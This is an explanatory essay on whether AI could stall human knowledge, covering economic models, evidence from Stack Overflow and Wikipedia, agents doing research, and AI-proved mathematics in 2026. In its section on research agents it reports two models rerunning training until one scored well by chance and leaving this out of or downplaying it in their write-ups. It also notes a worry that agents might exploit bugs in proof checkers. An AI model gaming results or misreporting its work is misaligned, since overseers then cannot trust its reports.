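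An elasticity of 5 is extreme, since it means that halving the payoff to effort cuts effort by 97%. A programmer with a tedious bug might well respond that sharply, but a medical student can't, because she has exams to pass. Acemoglu and colleagues say that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) rightly object that the whole result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured, which probably differs a great deal between professions. The threshold also depends on how effort turns into general knowledge. If a person's contribution grows with e^β instead of *e*, the threshold becomes 4/β, so collapse is much harder to produce when small efforts contribute nearly as much as large ones.

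But people could lose most of their general knowledge even if the elasticity were far below 4. In the first example it was 1, and the AI still cut effort by 93%.

A collapse could also take a very long time. Changes in the world add at most Σ² to the variance in each period, so even if everyone in the second example stopped learning, *X* would take about 7,000 periods to fall from 5.7 to 0.0014. Until then, people could rebuild their knowledge by giving up the AI. Below that level, the loss would be permanent. In a smaller group, the loss would become permanent sooner.

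The term "knowledge collapse" originally meant something milder than it does in this model. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used it for a narrowing of what people know. In Peterson's simulations, people can draw on the full range of knowledge or use a cheaper AI, whose answers cluster around the most common views. When the AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it has no discount, because unusual ideas drop out. People can resist this by seeking out unusual ideas, but only if they know enough to suspect that these are valuable. Common knowledge survives, but everyone may have forgotten an idea that later turns out to matter.

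### Less accurate advice, or better pooling

In the long run, the people in the model are best off with a moderately accurate AI. More accurate advice helps them directly, but each improvement helps less once the advice is already good. It also reduces general knowledge, and each further loss does more harm when little is left. In the first example, long-run welfare (the probability of success minus a penalty for effort) is 0.50 without AI. It peaks at about 0.52 when the AI's accuracy is about 0.6, then falls to 0.36 at an accuracy of 4.

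Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random noise to AI advice. If knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovered, and then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes both phases as necessary in general. In the paper, a society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the first phase.

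The cap would be very hard to defend to the people living under it. In the first example, limiting the AI to an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 4 would cut the first group's success rate from 70% to 58%. In medicine, some patients would die so that doctors several generations later could know more. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse, and that getting all of them to hold back would require international regulation of something hard even to define.

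The regulator would also have to set the AI's accuracy precisely, though nobody knows the level beyond which collapse is the only possible outcome. As the group that pools its knowledge becomes very large, the best accuracy approaches a fraction 1/α of that level. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this leaves a margin of safety. But collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so whenever collapse is a risk, the fraction is more than 80%.

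The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for instance through open repositories and professional networks, which raises *I*. This has no downside in the model, and Kallel and El Louadi also prefer it. However, it gives only limited protection, because the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of *I*. In a large group, pooling ten times as much effort raises the tolerable accuracy by less than 1.2, while the AI's actual accuracy has no upper limit.

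AI might do some of the pooling itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that pools knowledge better as its advice gets more accurate, and find that general knowledge still dwindles unless the pooling improves exponentially and fast enough. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that systems trained on a particular topic or community improve learning, but replacing them with one global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing.

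### Machines that discover, and people who learn anyway

The AI in the baseline model adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption is wrong for an AI that makes discoveries, as current systems do. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes any biologist can use.

Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this in an extension on "synthetic data", in which machines contribute a fixed amount of general knowledge, τ_syn, in every period:

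X_next = [Σ² + (X + λ_G·I·e + τ_syn)⁻¹]⁻¹

Knowledge can no longer fall to zero and stay there, because the machines always add some. For any given machine contribution, τ_syn, more accurate advice still discourages human effort and lowers the level at which knowledge settles. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data cannot fully replace human knowledge. They think synthetic data works best where a machine can check its own results, as in games and formal proofs, which excludes much of science.

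But the same progress in AI that improves advice is likely to raise τ_syn too, so there is little reason to hold it fixed. In the first example, people added about 0.15 to general knowledge per period before the AI came. If machines add the same amount, *X* settles at about 1.19, slightly higher than it was without AI, and people supply only about 7% of the new knowledge.

The model also restricts the AI to telling the doctor about her patient, never about medicine, so a doctor who knows no medicine cannot use the answer. An actual AI can also recommend the drug, as the oracle does with its vaccine. Such advice would still go out of date unless someone kept up with new diseases, but a machine could do that.

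Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead that everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period. In real societies generations overlap, and many older experts devote themselves to passing on what they know. They do it for their apprentices and their reputations, so accurate AI advice gives them no reason to stop. Their contribution would enter the second equation in the same place as τ_syn, so zero would again no longer be a resting point.

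Robbins is right about the mathematics, but today's older experts were once novices who had to work things out for themselves. If Ide is right that automation separates novices from good experts, there will be fewer such experts in forty years. Robbins's experts would then only delay the decline unless someone kept training their successors.

People also learn because they are curious or because their profession expects it, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. The effort needed to maintain a stock of knowledge grows roughly with the square of the stock, so a hundredth of the effort can maintain about a tenth of the knowledge. If people in the first example kept up a third of their old effort out of curiosity, *X* would settle at about 0.74 instead of 0.23. Such learning is probably the best reason to doubt a total collapse, since every society has had some people who study things for no reward.

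### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Nobody can measure *X* directly, but websites where people share what they have learned keep good records of their posts. One is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two were mathematics sites, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly at the time, and two served programmers in Russia and China, where people could not easily use ChatGPT. Within six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. New users and experts cut back about equally, and readers' votes on the posts barely changed, so the site was not just losing its worst material.

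Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then fell by another 20,000 in just half a year. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), new questions dropped from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper treats AI as having sped up the decline, not as its only cause.

The questions that disappeared were mostly easy. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI to grade 54,600 questions about Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 7%. If the number of advanced questions had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by about 72%, which is close to the site's actual fall. This is only a rough check, because the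 samples and dates differ, but it suggests that programmers may still be asking almost as many hard questions in public as before. Easy questions have probably been answered before and add little to general knowledge, so much less knowledge may have been lost than the fall in posts suggests.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found apparent effects as large as the published ones. They conclude that earlier studies may have mistaken existing trends for an effect of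 AI.

This is a serious problem for studies that compare a site only with its own past. It matters less for the Stack Overflow result, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with others over the same months and the fall was far steeper than the earlier trend. The main Reddit comparison also ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet started using AI. Still, evidence from one programming site gives only narrow support to a theory about all knowledge.

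The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked a ChatGPT model to write encyclopedia articles and compared them with the real ones. Articles the model could imitate well lost readers relative to the rest. Differences in editing were small and mostly not statistically significant. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also worked on this study, and their later paper cites it as evidence that people are producing less on Wikipedia, which overstates its findings. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the twelve languages they studied.

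Editors may react more slowly than readers. Pew Research Center notes that the Wikimedia Foundation reported a fall of about 8% in Wikipedia's human page views in 2025 and attributed it to AI. Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, explains in *Wikipedia at 25* that people have typically become editors after noticing a mistake in an article, so fewer readers now could mean fewer editors later. Since 2016, monthly registrations have fallen by 36% while edits have risen by 37%, so fewer newcomers are joining as the work grows. But much of the decline in registrations came before ChatGPT, and Henner mainly blames a change in how younger people look for information.

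In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) built a rival model in which AI systems also write for the shared archive, so it can keep growing while people write less of it. When they fitted the model to Wikipedia, they found that AI additions had risen since ChatGPT's release and human additions had fallen.

Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers who leave Stack Overflow may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. Other programmers can't read those chats, so they lose about as much as if the reasoning had stopped, but the companies that run the AI systems can still learn from them. Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing the theory by watching whether AI advice gets worse as shared knowledge declines. This would test only their simplified version of the theory. In the original, the advice stays accurate and people lose the ability to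 use it. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model an AI that deteriorates because its developers train it on its own output.

### Which halt the model supports

In the baseline model, a collapse stops all discovery, but only because the machines never discover anything. If they do, general knowledge can hold steady or grow while the human share of new knowledge falls to a few per cent, which is close to a halt of human discovery. We can't use the model to tell whether human understanding would halt too, because everyone in it can use all the shared knowledge without studying. A machine's result that no human can follow would count as much as any other towards *X*, the stock of shared knowledge.

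The model also fits some sciences better than others. General knowledge declines in it only because the world keeps changing, which is true of infectious diseases and financial markets but not of the laws of physics. When the world doesn't change, Σ² is zero, the second equation becomes X_next = X + λ_G·I·e, and general knowledge never declines. With the constants of the first example, people using the AI would keep adding to it indefinitely, at about a fourteenth of the speed they would eventually reach without the AI.

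A permanent stall is the hardest result to get from the model. It requires an elasticity above 4, no steady contribution from machines or enthusiasts, and a stock of shared knowledge so low that even giving up AI would not revive it. Otherwise, people could restart their own research by giving up the AI's advice. But each of them would be worse off without that advice, so a steep decline in human discovery could last as long as the AI did.

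## How much research AI does, and its effect on what scientists study

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, general knowledge can survive a steep fall in human effort if machines contribute enough knowledge. Their contribution today varies widely between fields. AI systems have solved famous open problems in pure mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Most other research has no such check, and someone has to judge which questions are worth asking and which answers are good.

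### What AI agents can do by themselves

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and some of the best figures come from them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates how often its agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) finish a research task without further help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

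Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model for its users).

Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is hard to know how much to trust it.

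In all these tasks, a person has already decided what is worth doing. Two experiments in 2026 gave agents a whole research project instead.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch allowed for the method's slower training. It seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

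Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out.

An AI that does this is not aligned even with present requests, since Epoch plainly wanted a real improvement. For now, such behaviour gives people a reason to study an AI's results closely. If developers make their systems honest, people will have less reason to do so, and the research will more closely resemble the work of the oracle whose answers nobody checks.

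In the other experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1.

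The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

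Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so the poor grades reflect weak judgement more than dishonesty.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them less open to a different approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the weakness was not limited to one model.

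GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher on Epoch's test, apparently because it had memorized the human technique from its training data, but it still fell short of the original result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) finds that neither of these November models, nor four others, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. Agents' research judgement may not stay poor for long.

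### What people still do

Agents have also begun to find new things in the natural sciences. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its agents had searched a huge database of DNA and found a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the tool biologists use to edit genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the agents did this mostly on their own, but that the company's experts do not know what the system does. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that the claim has proved controversial.

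People had told the agents to search, and finding out what the enzymes do will probably take laboratory work. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains why biology is harder to automate than mathematics. A program can generate thousands of candidate solutions to a mathematical problem and check each one at almost no cost. A biological test is slow and expensive, and may answer only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik calls the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

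Robots can run some of those experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where a robot called Eve studies brewer's yeast. The system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. But yeast is cheap and grows fast. A clinical trial would still need patients and years of follow-up, no matter how clever its designer was.

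In late 2026, people still choose most of the problems, carry out most of the physical experiments and judge whether the results are any good, so human discovery has not halted. Of these tasks, judging results matters most for human understanding, because a scientist who can no longer tell a good result from a bad one cannot challenge the AI's work. Scientists may also have learned to judge results by doing the routine work that AI agents are now taking over.

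### Whether AI narrows science

Even if people still choose the problems, AI can influence which ones they choose. The main study of this effect is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

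To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's labels. The model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total.

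To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random from a field, worked out the average position, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

Here p_i is the position of paper *i*, c is the average position, and KE is the *knowledge extent*. They calculated KE for 1,000 samples of AI papers and 1,000 samples of other papers in each field. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

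| Measure | AI-assisted science compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time before leading a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |
| Knowledge extent | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between follow-on papers | 22% lower |

The last row shows *engagement*, a measure of how much scientists respond to one another. If ten papers cite the same earlier work, they form 45 pairs, and engagement is the proportion of those pairs in which the later paper also cites the other. Low engagement suggests that scientists are gathering around a popular result without building on one another's work, a pattern Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds".

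AI may not have caused these differences, because scientists who use AI may have had more money or ambition to begin with. Hao and colleagues found that the gap in output remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they cannot fully establish causation.

We would also expect a gap for a statistical reason. The career analysis counts a scientist as an AI user if she has published at least one AI-assisted paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have about a 20% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with three papers about 2%. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect on productivity. Matching people on their early careers would not fully remove this bias, since their later papers count too.

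The career figures are also old. Hao and colleagues left out scientists who were still publishing after 2022, because nobody could yet know how their careers would end. We can therefore learn little from this result about scientists who have used chatbots for most of their careers.

The narrowing result comes from comparing equal samples of AI papers and other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has become narrower over time. Adding AI papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics, so science would become narrower only if scientists wrote them instead of more varied papers. That is plausible, because the rewards in the table are large and scientists' time is limited, but Hao and colleagues did not measure it. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than the papers citing a non-AI paper.

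Knowledge extent depends entirely on the most distant paper in each sample, so it is a rather fragile measure. But AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, how evenly papers spread across topics, so the result is probably not due to a few unusual papers.

Most of the "AI" in this study analyzes data rather than answering questions. Support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, were among the most common methods. Large language models were also common in recent papers, but a scientist who asked a chatbot which gene to study and never mentioned it would count as not using AI. Hao and colleagues find that scientists use AI where there are large datasets, which concentrates research there and draws it away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

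If scarce data are the cause, an AI that supplies data should have the opposite effect, and AlphaFold already has. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had mapped, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already available. Biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions to help them. Hill and Stein have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

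Language models have also had mixed effects. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in papers posted online before peer review. After scientists began using a language model, they posted about 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the website. The gains were especially large for many researchers in Asia, who often write in a second language. But polished prose was no longer a reliable sign of good work. Among papers with AI-assisted writing, those with more complex language were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern.

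Kusumegi's team also found that AI-assisted search led readers to newer and less-cited work, which is some evidence against AI narrowing what scientists study. The effect seems to depend on what people use AI for, since a scientist can use one system to find an obscure paper and another to analyse the same dataset as everyone else.

### How good advice can make research converge

None of these studies covers what might happen if most scientists asked the same few AI systems what to study. Even if the systems made no mistakes, scientists could lose some of their *epistemic independence*, the ability to form, check and reject beliefs without relying on one or a few AI systems.

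Suppose a hundred laboratories want to cure a disease, and there are ten possible approaches. The best has a 30% chance of working, and each of the others has a 10% chance. Every laboratory asks the same AI which approach is most promising, and it correctly names the best one. If they all follow this advice, the chance of a cure is 30%. If they instead spread themselves evenly across all ten, the chance is about 73% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹), assuming that the approaches succeed or fail independently and that ten laboratories are enough to test each one.

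An AI could fix this problem fairly simply by taking into account what other laboratories are doing when it advises each one. A laboratory that shares the best approach with 99 others has about a 0.3% chance of being the first to find the cure, whereas one that has a worse approach to itself has a 10% chance. The AI would therefore send most laboratories to other approaches, which would be better for both them and the patients. A system that every laboratory consults is well placed to do this, if its developer can find a way to use this information without revealing any laboratory's secrets.

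But the AI can only spread people across the approaches it knows about. If an approach that would have worked isn't on its list, a hundred laboratories choosing from that list would all miss it, even though scientists with different training and hunches might have found it on their own.

Checking becomes less reliable in a similar way. Scientists trust a result more when a second team confirms it, because the second team is unlikely to make the same mistake. If both teams had the same AI write their analysis, any blind spot in the AI would affect both, and their agreement would be weaker evidence, though nobody would notice a difference as long as the AI was right.

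The best-known account of this danger is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett. They compare the danger to that of farming a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole harvest open to one disease. In a *monoculture of knowing*, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. In a *monoculture of knowers*, they treat AI as an objective substitute for people with different backgrounds and points of view.

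Messeri and Crockett think these monocultures are hard to notice from inside because of three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do because an AI can give them the answer. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And they may believe an AI has no point of view, although its developers and training data have given it one. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less, which would be a step towards stalling human understanding.

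Their argument draws on psychological research into how people overestimate their understanding, especially when they rely on someone else's knowledge. They did not measure whether scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding in this way. The concentration that Hao and colleagues found is consistent with a monoculture of knowing, but those scientists may know that they are moving toward topics with more data.

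Scientists have never been fully independent in this sense. Most chemists learn from similar textbooks, use similar instruments, and apply for grants from a few funders whose reviewers know one another. A good AI might weaken these habits by pointing out work from a neighbouring field. It would be worse than a shared textbook mainly because it can take part in every step of research, from choosing the question to reviewing the paper, leaving no step where a different way of thinking could catch a mistake. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that several local AI systems can inform people better than one global system, which suggests keeping a variety of them. But systems that learned from much the same data could share blind spots even if rival companies built them.

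### More papers, less progress?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the experiment with the two unpublished papers, go further and argue that AI could make science slower. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they note that the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century while progress, by several measures, has stayed level or slowed. If producing papers is not what holds science back, producing them faster will not help. They compare this to widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Requarth uses the same image in *AI won't fix a broken system*.

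Scientists' limited attention is one possible bottleneck. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that in fields with very many papers, citations go mostly to work that is already famous, and new ideas rarely gain wide attention. Peer review is another possible bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. If AI doubles the number of submissions, overworked reviewers will presumably do worse.

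Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI can make accurate predictions from a bad theory. For centuries, astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth predicted the planets' movements quite well by adding smaller circles to the larger ones. Modern AI would have been very good at this. Scientists who can already predict everything they want to predict have little reason to look for a better explanation.

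Progress may have slowed for other reasons. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If people made the easy discoveries first, each new one needs more work, and science needs the cheap research labour that AI could provide. This does not refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because ideas could be getting harder to find while reviewers also have too many papers to handle. But a slowdown during a rise in the number of papers isn't enough to show that the rise caused it.

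AI could also help with the queue, since it can read every paper in a field. In the Kirgis experiment, AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that human experts considered most serious, but gave them no more weight than trivial complaints. One AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The others were much harsher, but both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so it doesn't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

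AI seems to have sped up progress, and not just output, in at least one field, AI research itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI, because a computer can run the experiments and score the results.

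James Evans, who worked on both the *Nature* study and the one on large fields, thinks better tools could reverse the narrowing. His group's University of Chicago summary, *The Thrill of Surprise*, calls for AI "tuned to surprise" that helps scientists gather new kinds of observations instead of reanalysing old ones. Developers could build such systems, but the summary predicts that incentives will keep pushing scientists towards what they already know unless someone deliberately intervenes. A young researcher who needs three papers before her contract ends will probably not choose a tool tuned to surprise.

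Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, slowing science is very different from stopping it for good. If AI halved the speed of medical research from 2026 onwards, a treatment that would have arrived in 2050 would arrive in 2074. Many people could die in the meantime, but the delay would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

Convergence on the same topics also gives scientists a reason to study neglected ones. The longer everyone ignores a topic, the more easy discoveries are likely to be left in it, and the more a laboratory or country can gain by being the first to return. Convergence could still persist if funders used the same AI to judge proposals and it kept rejecting unusual ones, or if nobody was left who could do research without it. The stall would be permanent only if at least one of these conditions held in every country.

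The worry that AI will make accurate predictions from a bad theory comes closest to describing a lasting stall, because no failure would alert anyone to the problem. Earth-centred astronomy lasted for about fourteen centuries after Ptolemy set out its most influential version. It ended because people such as Copernicus knew the system well enough to be dissatisfied with it and work out a rival. An astronomer who had only ever asked a machine for the positions of the planets would have had no reason to be dissatisfied.

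## Mathematics in 2026, after AI solved leading open problems

Mathematicians already have a machine-generated answer that they know is correct but cannot explain. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within a day, other mathematicians confirmed by computer that the proof is correct, but nobody has read it through yet.

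### The results of 2026

The Riemann proof was one of several results in which AI did much or all of the work:

| Date | Problem | Answer | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse | False | A counterexample short enough for a tweet |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, about whether a smooth fluid flow can break down | It can | A manuscript and a computer-checkable version |
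| 20 November | Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force on the fluid | It still can | A rough paper and a computer-checkable version |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread | True | 17 million lines of code and no paper |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, about whether some algebraic expressions take enormously many steps to compute | True | Written proofs and computer-checkable versions |
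| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem, about whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller space into itself | No | A five-page paper and a computer-checkable version |

*Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covers Claude's invariant subspace paper in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

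The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys the standard equations of motion can reach a point where the equations break down. OpenAI announced in September that a fluid can, and published a manuscript and a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this kind of check is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

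But checking the Lean proof does not verify the manuscript. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared OpenAI's Lean proof with its manuscript and found that they do not correspond. Mathematicians therefore knew the answer but not whether the manuscript gave the reason for it.

In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University produced a stronger solution, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the highest prize in mathematics), ranked that day's results by how "digested" they were. He put a related theorem about frictionless fluids first, because people can read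 its proof, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof and then the Riemann proof. The strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof is broadly clear, but somebody still has to write it up properly. A computer constructs a flow that nearly satisfies the equations while repeating itself at different scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

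Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. For a billion, the formula gives 50,849,235, and the true count is 50,847,534. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is that all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

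Alpöge steered the search himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months, whereas Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

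Alpöge did not publish a paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person about 34 years to read at twenty pages a day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge released only the Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

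The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe four checks:

1. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement, in case the code proved something easier.
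4. Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

One proof checker would not have been enough. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. Still, he created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

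According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude wrote the core of con-leche, so the same model supplied a key idea and helped build a tool for checking it. That would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters little here because checkers written by other people produced the same result.

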